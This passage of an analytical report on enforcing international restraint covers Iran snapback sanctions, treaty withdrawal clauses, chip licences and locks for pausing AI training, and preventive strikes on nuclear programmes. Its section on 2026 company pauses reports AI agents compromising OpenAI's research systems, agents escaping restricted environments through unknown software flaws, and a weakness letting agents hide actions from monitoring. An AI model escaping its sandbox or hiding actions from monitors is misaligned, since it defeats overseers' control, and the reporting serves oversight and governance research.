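
Russia and China rejected the result, arguing that the E3 had skipped the deal's dispute procedure and had lost the right to use the snapback by breaking their own commitments. They said the old sanctions had ended permanently when Resolution 2231 expired as scheduled on 18 October. The United Nations' *UN / IRAN SNAPBACK* records a statement by Iran's ambassador, who called the procedure unlawful and said that Iran "recognized no obligation to implement it".

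Some governments did apply the penalty. The European Union restored its own matching sanctions within two days. Restoring the old resolutions also revived a committee to oversee the sanctions and a panel of experts to investigate breaches, but these needed new decisions that the snapback did not cover. The committee had no chair because Council members could not agree on one. The United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over 'Snapback' Sanctions* reports that in March 2026 members had to vote on whether they could hold a meeting about the sanctions, and that eleven voted to proceed while Russia and China voted against.

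Russia and China also rejected eight candidates for the panel. On 10 September 2026 they opposed another attempt to revive the committee, according to Massoud's *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (2026). The IAEA's board had voted the day before to report Iran to the Council for non-compliance. A week later, the United States proposed extending the panel's mandate for a year. Eleven members voted for the proposal, but Russia and China vetoed it, according to The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran* (2026).

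The drafters made the penalty automatic but left everything needed to supervise it dependent on a Council decision. They could, for example, have named a chair in advance to serve until the Council agreed on another, and let the panel's mandate continue unless the Council voted to end it. Russia and China might not have accepted such terms in 2015. Even a working panel could only have reported breaches, since each government enforces sanctions within its own territory.

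Russia and China both had interests in refusing. Britain accused Russia of obtaining Iranian-designed drones for its war in Ukraine, and the restored resolutions ban arms deals with Iran. But Britain is Russia's opponent, and without a panel there is no agreed account of who is trading what. Siasat's *Russia, China veto UN bid to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026) mentions that willing governments could form a monitoring team as a substitute, as they did after Russia vetoed the North Korea panel in 2024. Such a team could publish evidence, but Russia and China would have little reason to accept its findings.

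Sanctions deter less when third states ignore them. In the earlier example of a loss four times the gain, a 20% chance of detection was enough to deter. If third states cut that loss in half by ignoring the sanctions, the chance has to rise to 33%. If they cut it by three-quarters, it has to rise to 50%.

### What remains after the threat has been carried out

Before the end of September 2025, the E3 could simply offer Iran not to restore sanctions. Once the sanctions were back, the E3 could no longer threaten to restore them, but could still offer to help lift them in exchange for concessions. In September 2026, France's ambassador described the sanctions as "a crucial instrument to encourage Iran" to return to its obligations.

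That offer is harder for Iran to believe. Lifting the sanctions takes a new resolution, with nine votes and no veto, so any one of the United States, Britain and France could keep them in place. A snapback designed to make relief more certain might have suspended the sanctions automatically once the IAEA confirmed certain steps, unless members voted to keep them. The relief may also be worth less than it was in 2015, because it would not remove the separate American sanctions, and Russia and China already reject the UN ones.

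A penalty applied in instalments would still have some deterrent effect after the first instalment. If Iran lost another tenth of its sanctions relief for every three months of violation, it would still have most of that relief to lose after the first three months, and accusers could respond to a small breach without ending the deal. But instalments would do little to deter a fast breakout. A state that can produce enough material for a bomb in a few weeks would lose only a tenth of its relief by then, so the parties would also need a large penalty for the most dangerous violations.

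Iran did not restore full inspection after the snapback, and in November 2025 it declared the Cairo arrangement over. A year later, the United States and the E3 said that inspectors had been able to work only at the Bushehr power plant since February 2026, and that the IAEA had lost track of the highly enriched uranium for about 18 months. Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections* reports their statement and the agency's conclusion that it could not rule out the diversion of declared nuclear material.

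The agency therefore lost track of the uranium around the time of the June 2025 bombing, before the E3 acted, so the snapback cannot have caused the loss. The snapback did not reverse the loss either. Iran attributes its refusal to the danger of further attacks. In November 2026 it told the agency that talks on monitoring could not proceed under that threat, according to The New Indian Express' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026). Because a war was under way for much of the period, we can't infer from this case how Iran would have responded to the sanctions alone.

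It is just as hard to tell how well the snapback deterred Iran earlier. Iran largely kept to the deal until 2019, but it was also receiving some of its benefits. After the American withdrawal removed many of those benefits, the snapback did not stop Iran from exceeding the deal's limits.

### Lawful exits

A state that no longer wants to obey a treaty may be able to leave it. Many arms control treaties let a party withdraw if it gives notice and decides for itself that "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, compares such clauses and considers what an AI treaty might take from them. The table shows some of these cases and adds the INF Treaty.

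| Treaty | Notice | Who has used the clause |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Two years, no reason required | Japan, in 1934 |
| NPT, 1968 | Three months | North Korea, in 1993 and 2003 |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Three months | Nobody |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Six months | United States, in 2001 |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Six months | United States, in 2019 |
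| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, 2017 | Twelve months, longer during a war | Nobody |

Joining a treaty is less risky for a government if it can later withdraw. Finke argues that a treaty which leaves too little room for national decisions is also more likely to be violated. A state that can withdraw openly has less need to cheat in secret, and its rivals learn that it is leaving before its obligations end.

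The notice gives warning only if the state honours it. In 2003 North Korea claimed that its withdrawal would take effect the next day, because it had already served all but one day of its notice in 1993. Many governments still do not recognise the withdrawal, but this did not bring the inspectors back. The NPT also lets its members enrich uranium under inspection, so a state can lawfully assemble much of what it needs for a bomb and then leave. In 2009 the Security Council declared that a state remains responsible for violations it committed before withdrawing, but this declaration does not cover a state that complied until it left.

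A threat to leave is harder to interpret than a formal notice. Tehran Times' *130 Iranian lawmakers call for legal process to withdraw from NPT* reports that the lawmakers complained of attacks on nuclear sites and of spying through inspections. Zee News' *Is Iran getting closer to its first nuke?* reports that in early October 2026 the withdrawal proposal was on the parliament's agenda, but Iran was still a member of the treaty and its foreign ministry said it would keep to it for as long as it remained one. By late October members of parliament had registered ten withdrawal proposals, according to UA.News' *Iran registers 10 proposals to withdraw from NPT*. These may be preparations for a bomb, a protest against the attacks or a way to bargain with the United States, and an outside government would see much the same speeches in each case.

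A formal notice of withdrawal can frighten a rival into attacking. Suppose the rival thinks there is a 10% chance that a state is planning a breakout, and that half of states with such plans would give notice, compared with 5% of states without them. After a notice, the rival's estimate rises to about 53%, far above the 17% at which the suspicious state in the earlier example attacked. The rival also knows when inspectors will lose their right of access, which gives it a reason to strike before then.

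Finke recommends four months' notice of withdrawal for an AI treaty that limits the computing used in training. The concern is that a state outside the treaty might suddenly acquire enough chips to compete, and the members would need time to stay ahead. Four months is about how long the fastest construction of a leading AI data centre has taken so far. This is a weakness if the withdrawing state is itself the danger, because it could start building on the day it gave notice and have the data centre ready when its obligations ended.

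Finke would omit the withdrawal clause if no outside state had a realistic chance of developing the most advanced AI. Otherwise, the parties could forbid new construction and give inspectors wider access during the notice period. In the example above, a clean report from inspectors who catch 95% of breakouts and wrongly accuse 5% of innocent states would bring suspicion back down from 53% to about 6%.

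## Systems that pause unless permission is renewed

A state that withdraws from a treaty can use its notice period to prepare a breakout, because its machines keep running when the agreement ends. With a safe default, each machine would instead stop when its permission ran out, and nobody would have to make an accusation or hold a vote. The machines would also stop if relations became so bad that the parties no longer dealt with each other.

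Most designs for AI build the pause mechanism into the chip. Of the eight proposed agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, four include off-switches and three include licences that work through firmware, the built-in software that controls a chip.

### A licence for each chip

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a chip licence as a temporary password that unlocks a set amount of work. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, designed a version that manufacturers could add to some existing chips with a firmware update. This design was meant partly to deter smuggling, since a smuggled chip would stop working once the regulator declined to renew its licence.

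The licence is a small file that contains the chip's identity number, a serial number and an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks that pace the chip's work. The regulator signs the file with a secret key, and the chip checks the signature against a matching public key in its firmware. The process then works as follows:

1. When the chip starts up, or has used its allowance, it looks in its memory for a new licence.
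2. It checks that the licence is for this chip, that the serial number is higher than any it has used before, and that the signature is genuine.
3. If the licence passes, the chip records the serial number, adds the allowance to a meter and runs normally. Otherwise it requests a licence and does no other work.
4. The meter counts down as the chip runs. At zero, the chip halts and goes back to the first step.

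Petrie's example licence allows 10^15 cycles, which a chip running at two billion cycles a second would use in about six days. The chip's owner can request licences by email and load them by hand, so the chip does not need an internet connection.

Some designs slow the chip instead of stopping it. Ansari describes one in which an unlicensed chip falls to 1% of its normal performance. That would cripple a small data centre, but a million chips at 1% can do as many calculations as 10,000 at full speed. If the slowed chips worked together efficiently, they could complete a 10^24 FLOP training run in about three days.

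Refusing to renew a licence has no effect until the current one runs out. At the chip speed assumed earlier, 10,000 chips with fresh 30-day licences could still perform about 10^25 operations, ten times the level at which Scher and colleagues would ban training. With one-day licences, they could perform only about 3.5 × 10^23.

Very short licences may be hard to provide, however. To stop owners from using a licence twice, Petrie suggests having the chip record each one by blowing a fuse that nobody can restore. A chip may have only tens or hundreds of spare fuses. If it had 100, used one for each licence and lasted four years, each licence would have to cover about two weeks. Alternatively, the chip could generate a new random number for every request and accept only a reply that contained it. With the fuse design, owners might also save up licences to keep the chip running after a refusal,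 so regulators would need proof that a chip had used its old licences before they issued more.

### Rules that expire

A licence of this kind switches the whole chip on or off, whatever the chip is doing. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEGs) would be more selective. The AI chip would share a sealed enclosure with a "guarantee processor", which would monitor the chip's instructions and data and block forbidden work. If someone broke into the enclosure, the device would erase its secret keys or permanently disable the chip. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) covers both building these parts into new chips and adding them to existing ones.

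*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a scheme in which the rules themselves would also expire. Each version lasts for a set period, such as three months. The participating governments sign the next version, and a chip locks if it hasn't received that version by the end of the period. Owners therefore can't keep using an older, looser version after governments have agreed on a stricter one.

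Al Ramiah and colleagues combine several such devices in their 2025 proposal for a "Compute Pause Button". Chips would have licences and limits on how much computing they could do, and trained models would be encrypted so that they ran only on approved chips. A registry would track chips and their buyers, and export controls and production quotas would limit supply. The authority in charge would trigger a pause by no longer renewing licences.

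A developer might try to get around a limit on each chip by splitting a forbidden run into many small pieces. Under the proposed solution, guarantee processors would attach a receipt to each intermediate result showing how much computing went into it. Adding up the receipts for a finished model would give the total computing used.

Most of the parts needed for a credible pause mechanism do not exist, although Al Ramiah and colleagues argue that such mechanisms already do. They themselves say that flexHEGs need several years of research and that firmware licences offer little resistance to tampering. The table uses Ansari's ratings from April 2026 and Petrie's estimates.

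| Part | State of development |
|---|---|
| Paying to unlock features of a processor | Intel has offered this commercially |
| Blocking altered or outdated firmware | Present in Nvidia's H100, according to its documentation |
| Checking licences in firmware | Designed; about three months to a first working version and up to a year to deployment |
| Off-switches spread through the chip's circuits | Designed, but need research and development |
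| A guarantee processor in a sealed enclosure | Designed, but needs research and development |
| Several governments jointly approving a training run | An idea without a prototype |

### What it would take to trust the chip

Each government would have to believe that the lock worked in its rival's chips and that the rival had no secret way to control the government's own chips. Aarne and Petrie suggest that experts from both sides could examine an existing design, or develop a new one together and justify every choice. If the governments could not cooperate that closely, each could make its own guarantee processor. Every device would contain both processors and would lock if their outputs differed. The second processor might raise the added cost from about 5% to 10%.

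The factories would also need monitoring. Aarne and Petrie propose resident observers from each side and detailed tests on about one finished device in a thousand. If someone slipped 1,000 altered devices into production, the sample would have a 63% chance of including at least one. With 10,000, the chance would be almost 100%. These figures assume that the tests recognise an altered device.

Sampling is much weaker protection against theft. A cheat needs thousands of altered devices to train a large model in secret, but may need only one to copy a finished model out of the protected system. The sample has a 0.1% chance of including that device.

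*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) acknowledges that the devices would be hard to build and could govern only the most advanced AI. A state with its own chip industry could also go back to making chips without locks and replace the locked ones, though Aarne and Petrie expect this to be slow enough for others to react. When the scheme began, almost all the world's AI chips would still be unlocked, so inspectors would have to track them by other means.

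### Who holds the keys

Suppose three governments can sign renewals. The number of signatures a chip requires determines who can stop whom.

| Signatures needed | Advantage | Danger |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | No government can cut off another | Each can quietly renew its own chips |
| Any two | No single government can stop everyone | Two can join to cut off the third |
| All three | Nobody can run chips without general consent | Any one can stop everyone, or demand concessions for its signature |

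Two rivals cannot settle a disagreement over renewal by majority vote. If either rival's signature is enough to keep the chips running, the lock restrains neither of them, and if both signatures are required, each rival can shut down the other's chips by refusing to sign.

That power could become a means of attack. Suppose both armies depend on AI, and a state that cuts off its rival's chips just before attacking raises its chance of winning from 0.50 to 0.62. A state attacked this way has a 0.38 chance, so the lock would create a first-strike advantage of 0.24 where none existed before. If the two sides' combined costs of war are 0.2, as in the earlier example based on Fearon's rule, no division of what they dispute will keep the peace.

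The danger is smaller if military systems and essential services stay outside the scheme. It also helps if one renewal covers every chip, because a state that refuses to sign then stops its own chips as well. But Aarne and Petrie point out that a state that had secretly broken the locks on its own chips could refuse and stop only its rivals' chips. They suggest letting a majority extend the existing rules when the parties cannot agree on new ones. If there are only two rivals, a majority would require at least one other party.

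Longer licences would also weaken the off-switch as a weapon, since the victim would have time to negotiate or find other chips. A 30-day licence gives the victim up to a month's warning, but it also gives a cheat with 10,000 chips enough time for the 10^25 operations calculated above.

### When a broken lock is worse than no lock

If one state finds a way round the locks, its rival is still bound by them. Aarne and Petrie show why this matters with a simple model in which keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each state, and losing the race or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. Suppose winning is worth 1.5 and a race has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe. A state that breaks out first and then has a probability *q* of winning can expect 1.5 × 0.9 × *q*, so it gains by breaking out only if *q* is above about 0.74.

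Without locks, a rival that discovers the breakout can start racing at once. If *q* is 0.6 in that case, breaking out is worth 0.81, and the state does better by complying. With locks, the rival may first have to work out how to free its own chips. If that raises *q* to 0.8, breaking out is worth 1.08. Gan's model of a pause has the same weakness, because cooperation ends sooner if the leader needs a month or two to restart.

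Aarne and Petrie therefore think that an agreement based on verification alone would probably be more stable than one enforced by locks. They make an exception if a few hours of forbidden work could bring a decisive advantage, because even immediate detection would come too late. The 0.74 threshold depends heavily on how much states want to win. If winning is worth 2 instead of 1.5, the threshold falls to about 0.56.

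### The cost of a mistaken stop

A missed renewal stops legitimate work. Suppose each of the three governments has a 1% chance of missing a monthly renewal because of a computer fault or a slow ministry. If chips need all three signatures to keep running, the chance of at least one mistaken stop in a year is about 30%. If any two signatures are enough, the chance is about 0.4%.

If an hour of one chip's time is worth $2, stopping for a day would cost the owner of 10,000 chips $480,000. Stopping all of the world's roughly 20 million advanced AI chips would cost close to $1 billion, not counting the harm to hospitals and other users. Governments that feared this might renew licences automatically, which would defeat the purpose of the lock.

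Aarne and Petrie suggest that a chip whose permission has expired could fall back to a limited mode, in which small groups of chips and approved models would still run. That would reduce the harm done by a mistake, or by a hostile government refusing to sign. They think this mode would be hard to build into early versions, because the chip would have to detect which work was harmless.

### Locks on nuclear weapons

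Nuclear weapons have had coded locks for more than sixty years. These locks, called permissive action links, prevent anyone from arming a warhead without the right code. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered them for American weapons stationed with NATO forces in Europe, where allied crews or a rogue officer might have used the weapons without permission. Later versions disable the weapon after too many wrong codes.

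These locks restrict the people who handle the weapon, but the American government holds the codes and can release them whenever it chooses. The locks therefore gave the Soviet Union no protection against a deliberate American attack. They did make an unauthorised attack less likely, and in Schelling's model of mutual fear, that can be enough to remove a calculating rival's reason to strike first.

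A chip licence that only the American government can sign would work similarly. It could stop a company or a smuggler, but it would not assure China that the American government was limiting its own projects. Such a system can bind a state only if someone outside that state holds a key. From 1959 to 1963, Britain and the United States shared control of the Thor missiles based in England, and a launch required a British and an American officer each to turn a key. But they were allies, and no nuclear state has given a rival a key to its weapons.

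Governments also worry that a lock will work when they don't want it to. British missile submarines have no equivalent code, so a crew can retaliate even if an attack has destroyed the government that would have sent the code. A state that came to depend on AI for its defence would have a similar reason to reject a lock that needed regular renewal from abroad.

### Pauses that rest on a company's word

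The companies that announced pauses in AI training in 2026 each decided what to stop and when to start again, and the pauses did not depend on locks.

Anthropic dropped its pause pledge in February. The pledge had a trigger, but Anthropic itself judged whether it had met the trigger and could rewrite the policy. Semafor reported that under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

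OpenAI's first stop of the summer came on 20 July, when it shut down a computing service used for training after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research systems, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through feedback on its attempts at tasks. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* attributes the pause to the attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that Astra might have reached OpenAI's Critical level for cyber capability.

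| Pause | Trigger | What stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 20 July | Agents had compromised its research systems | A computing service used for training | Some work resumed later |
| OpenAI, announced 18 August | The Hugging Face attack and evidence about Astra | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, also announced 18 August | The same | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Still on hold at the announcement, with no end date given |
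| OpenAI, 20 September | A research model gained limited internet access | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days |
| Anthropic, announced 30 November | No incident | The first stage of training for its next model | At least six weeks, until January |

Over the summer, Anthropic also halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks, according to its 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

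OpenAI described its summer pause as acting on its promise to respond, by slowing or stopping if necessary, whenever going ahead would pose "an unacceptable safety risk". OpenAI decides what counts as unacceptable, and the promise did not require a pause of two weeks or 11 days. The incidents prompted the pauses but did not trigger them automatically.

OpenAI also judged when it was safe to resume. During the September pause, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. According to OpenAI's account, quoted in the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents used previously unknown software flaws to escape and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October.

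It announced this only on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A day earlier, METR and Redwood Research, which evaluate AI safety, had reported weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system from a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the groups that it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but the groups had not verified the fixes.

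### Anthropic's delay, and what a rival could check

Anthropic's later delay affects pretraining, the first and most expensive stage, in which a model learns from a very large amount of data. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reported the delay on 30 November. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its files, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that no incident had prompted the decision. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling six weeks very substantial, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Giving up that much time makes the delay better evidence of restraint than a statement alone, but only if outsiders can tell that it happened.

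Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to help build the next one. Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026). The wait is a standing rule, so it is closer to a safe default than the other pauses. But it ends by itself and the work goes ahead unless Anthropic extends it, whereas a chip with an expired licence stays stopped.

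Rivals could check very little of what the companies announced. OpenAI's *pacing our model development* says that the company continued smaller training runs and customer services during its August pause. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic's smaller research continues too. A power meter at either company's data centres would therefore still have shown chips in use. To confirm the pause, a rival would have needed records of which models were in training and a way to check those records. For Anthropic's delay, it would also have needed to know when training would otherwise have begun.

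OpenAI announced that it had resumed training 22 days after it did so. In that time, 100,000 chips could perform about 7.6 × 10^25 operations. A rival that had paused because OpenAI had would have learned too late that OpenAI was training again.

Evaluators inside the companies could shorten such gaps. Anthropic agreed in October to let METR evaluate its models and safety practices, though a foreign government might not rely on an American organisation. Amodei also wants Congress to make such checks compulsory, but he rejects a general halt to AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable". KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* quotes an essay in which he adds that "we would stop" if Anthropic came to believe it could not build AI safely. A law could hold an American company to that promise but, like the lock on a warhead, would not bind the government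 that controlled it.

### How a pause ends

Anthropic has said it will extend its delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. States would instead need conditions that both sides could judge. Finke compares seven possible conditions for an agreement that limits training compute. In the table, "accuracy" means how well the condition tracks whether the danger has fallen, and "sovereignty" means how much freedom each state keeps.

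| Condition for relaxing the limit | Accuracy | Ease of verification | Sovereignty |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low |
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium |
| A global AI development project | Medium | High | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium |
| Conditions that the parties set later | Not rated | Not rated | High |

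A fixed end date is easy to verify, but developers can spend the pause preparing to race when it ends. An absence of incidents is weak evidence that lifting the limit would be safe, because larger models may be unsafe even if those under the limit are safe. Someone who wanted the pause to continue could also cause an incident on purpose.

Finke considers accuracy the most important quality, which favours progress in preparedness, meaning better safety research and a society more able to cope with advanced AI. Such progress is hard to measure. In one experiment that Finke cites, testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful answers, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days, so a pause that depended on the first result would have ended too soon.

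Finke recommends imposing the limit for five years and using that time to set up an organisation to propose the conditions for relaxing it. If the parties can't agree on those conditions, they may agree to extend the limit for two years or to end it. The proposal does not settle what happens if they agree on neither.

That gap matters because the default determines which side has to persuade the other. A government that wants to race only has to refuse to extend a fixed-term treaty, and the restraint ends. A chip lock that needs every party's signature keeps the chips off until permission is renewed, so any government that wants a permanent pause can get one by refusing to sign.

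Aarne and Petrie describe a compromise in which the rules start strict and can only become looser. Governments would first ban all computing above a moderate size, then permit particular kinds of work as they became convinced that each was safe. They would have to agree to each new permission and could not withdraw it later. This would prevent any government from using withdrawal to put pressure on a rival, but it would also prevent them from ending a permission if more efficient training methods made the permitted work dangerous.

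## Attacks on inspected nuclear programmes

A government that can check what its rival is doing should have less reason to attack it. Nuclear programmes offer the best test of this idea, because inspectors have worked for decades at sites that other governments considered bombing. Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, counts more than a dozen attacks since 1941 on nuclear facilities or materials in countries without nuclear weapons. Most came during wars, as when Iraq bombed Iran's unfinished power plant at Bushehr in the 1980s, so they are weak evidence of whether inspection makes attack less likely. Iraq, North Korea, Syria and Iran provide better evidence, because fear of a weapons programme was a main reason for attacking them or planning to.

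### Osirak, 1981

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad that had not yet started up. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Iraq belonged to the NPT, and IAEA safeguards covered the reactor. The agency's director general said the raid "was also an attack on the Agency's safeguards".

Inspectors had found no violation, but Israel doubted that they would detect a future one. Once the reactor was running, Iraq might have made plutonium by placing extra uranium around the core and removing it between inspections. Iraq could also leave the NPT on three months' notice and keep the reactor. Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, said that if his country had stood by, Saddam Hussein "would have produced his three, four, five bombs". Inspections of an unfinished reactor could not disprove this claim about what Iraq would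 do later.

Israel's government also said that it had to strike before the reactor started, because bombing it afterwards could spread radioactive material over Baghdad. Neither Iraq in 1981 nor Syria in 2007 was about to build a bomb, as Fuhrmann points out, but both had a reactor that was close to starting up.

Fuhrmann thinks the safeguards failed to reassure Israel mainly because of the two countries' history. Iraq had fought Israel in 1948 and 1973, and its leaders' hostile statements also made Israel harder to reassure.

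Reiter doubts in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq* that the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb by much, partly because the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium. France refused to help Iraq's nuclear programme afterwards, which was a real loss. But Iraq went on to develop uranium enrichment in the secret programme that inspectors missed until after the 1991 Gulf War.

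### North Korea, 1994

In North Korea, the inspectors' findings helped to start the crisis, because their samples contradicted the country's account of its plutonium. In May 1994 North Korea began unloading fuel from its reactor with no inspectors present, and a team that arrived soon afterwards confirmed that the work was under way. The fuel held enough plutonium for about five bombs. The Pentagon prepared a plan to strike the Yongbyon site. William Perry, then defence secretary, later wrote that he and his colleagues "were prepared to risk a war to stop it".

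They expected such a war to cause hundreds of thousands of casualties, because North Korean artillery could reach Seoul. In June former president Jimmy Carter held talks in Pyongyang that helped lead to the October deal that froze the plutonium plants.

Inspection had contributed to the danger by revealing the false declaration, but it also made the deal more credible. Under the freeze, inspectors stayed at Yongbyon and could see that the reactor was idle and that the unloaded fuel had not gone to the reprocessing plant. Without them, the United States would have had to take North Korea's word or rely on satellites. Fear of a ruinous war, which Fuhrmann gives as one reason for American restraint, might have prevented a strike even without inspectors.

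### Iraq, 2003

UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 after almost four years away. On 7 March 2003 the IAEA's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that three months of inspections had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme. His agency had also checked American and British claims. It concluded that documents describing an Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger were forged, and that aluminium tubes American officials thought were for centrifuges were more likely meant for rockets.

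Nine days later Vice President Dick Cheney said on television that he thought ElBaradei was wrong. The United States and its allies invaded on 20 March, giving Iraq's supposed chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes as their main reason. American investigators later found no active nuclear weapons programme. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* classes the invasion as a preventive war.

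A government could have had some reason to doubt the inspectors' report, since the IAEA had missed the secret programme before 1991. Suppose a government is 90% sure that a rival has a hidden programme, and that inspectors catch 80% of such programmes and wrongly accuse 5% of innocent states. After a clean report, the government should still be about 65% sure. The suspicious state in the earlier example attacked at 17%. Inspectors would have to catch about 98% of hidden programmes for a clean report to bring this government's estimate below that level.

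But ElBaradei's report found no programme and also undermined the evidence that had made American officials so sure there was one, so they should have lowered the 90% as well. Some of them would have wanted to remove Saddam whatever the inspectors reported about centrifuges.

### Syria, 2007

Syria was building a reactor at al-Kibar, in its eastern desert, with North Korean help. It had not told the IAEA about the reactor, and the agency's inspectors had never visited the site. Israel obtained photographs from inside the building, and American intelligence agencies agreed it was a reactor, although they had little evidence of a wider weapons programme.

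Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, asked President George W. Bush to bomb the reactor. Bush preferred diplomacy backed by the threat of force. In his memoir, which Fuhrmann quotes, he wrote that bombing a sovereign country without warning or a public justification "would create severe blowback". Israel carried out the attack itself on 6 September 2007 and destroyed the reactor. It did not publicly admit this until 2018, when it said the reactor had threatened Israel's existence.

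The two governments could have shown their evidence to the IAEA and pressed for an inspection of the site. That would have warned Syria and given it time to start the reactor or defend it. Al-Kibar therefore shows the weakness of inspecting only what a country declares, but it doesn't show how Israel would have responded to a good inspection.

### Iran: an attack on a programme that inspectors could partly see

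Under the 2015 deal, IAEA inspectors could visit Iran's enrichment plants every day and monitored the factories that made centrifuge parts. They repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping within the main limits. President Donald Trump nevertheless took the United States out of the deal in May 2018. He complained that inspectors lacked an unrestricted right to enter military sites and that the limits would expire. He also said that Iran could come close to a bomb even if it fully complied, an objection that no evidence of compliance could have answered.

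Iran reduced the inspectors' access as it expanded its programme. In February 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol, which had let them visit more places at short notice, and in June 2022 it removed the cameras described earlier. The agency could no longer tell how many centrifuges Iran had made. But its inspectors kept visiting the declared enrichment plants and measuring the uranium there until June 2025.

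By then Iran had more than 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%. This contained about 264 kg of uranium-235, enough for roughly ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. The agency knew a lot about the uranium, much less about the centrifuges, and little about any work on weapons.

On 12 June 2025, the day the agency's board found Iran in breach of its obligations, Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile after losing access* (Weiss, 2026) reports that inspectors were due to visit the plant the next day, but Israel began bombing Iran that day. Prime Minister Netanyahu said Iran could produce a nuclear weapon within a year, perhaps within months, and had taken new steps towards doing so. American intelligence agencies had said in March that Iran was not building a weapon. During the attacks, Grossi said his inspectors had no proof of a systematic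 effort to build one. The United States joined the attacks on 22 June, bombing three nuclear sites.

Those statements are easier to reconcile than they seem. Iran might have been able to enrich the uranium for a bomb within weeks without having decided to build one. Israel could accept everything the inspectors reported and still fear what Iran might decide next.

A second war began on 28 February 2026. The first strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and American and Israeli forces again hit nuclear sites, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Grossi Rules Out Confirming That Iran's Nuclear Programme Is Peaceful* (2026). By then, inspectors had been shut out of the bombed sites for eight months and could neither confirm nor allay suspicions about them.

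### Inspection in Iran in November 2026

Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, reports that the June 2025 strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three of Iran's enrichment plants known to have been working. Iran has not said what became of its highly enriched uranium, and inspectors can visit only the power plant at Bushehr.

Inspectors have still never seen the enrichment plant that Iran declared at Isfahan. Weiss reports that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does not know exactly where it is, although diplomats suspect that it lies in a tunnel complex that the attackers targeted. Satellite images show vehicles near those tunnels, but cannot show whether the plant holds any nuclear material. Grossi, the head of the IAEA, told reporters that he could not confirm that Iran's programme was peaceful, but the agency has seen no sign that Iran has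 tried to repair or rebuild the damaged sites.

Governments disagree about whether inspections should resume before the war ends. In October Grossi told the Security Council that Iran was legally obliged to give inspectors access (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026). In November his agency called it "critical" to resume verification "without further delay" and urged Iran to take "incremental steps" towards letting inspectors return (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*). According to Weiss, the agency also pressed Iran to account for its highly enriched uranium and to allow inspections at the bombed sites. Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, said that inspectors would not reach the damaged sites until the war had ended for good and Iran's conditions had been met. EconoTimes' *U.S. and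 European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access* (2026) adds that Iran has complained about an American offer of a reward for information about its nuclear programme.

### Who attacks, and whom

Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, collected every case they could find between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. They then tested statistically what set these cases apart. Three things made an attack, or serious thought of one, more likely:

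- The two states had fought each other before.
- The state with the nuclear programme was highly autocratic.
- The two states had very different foreign policy interests.

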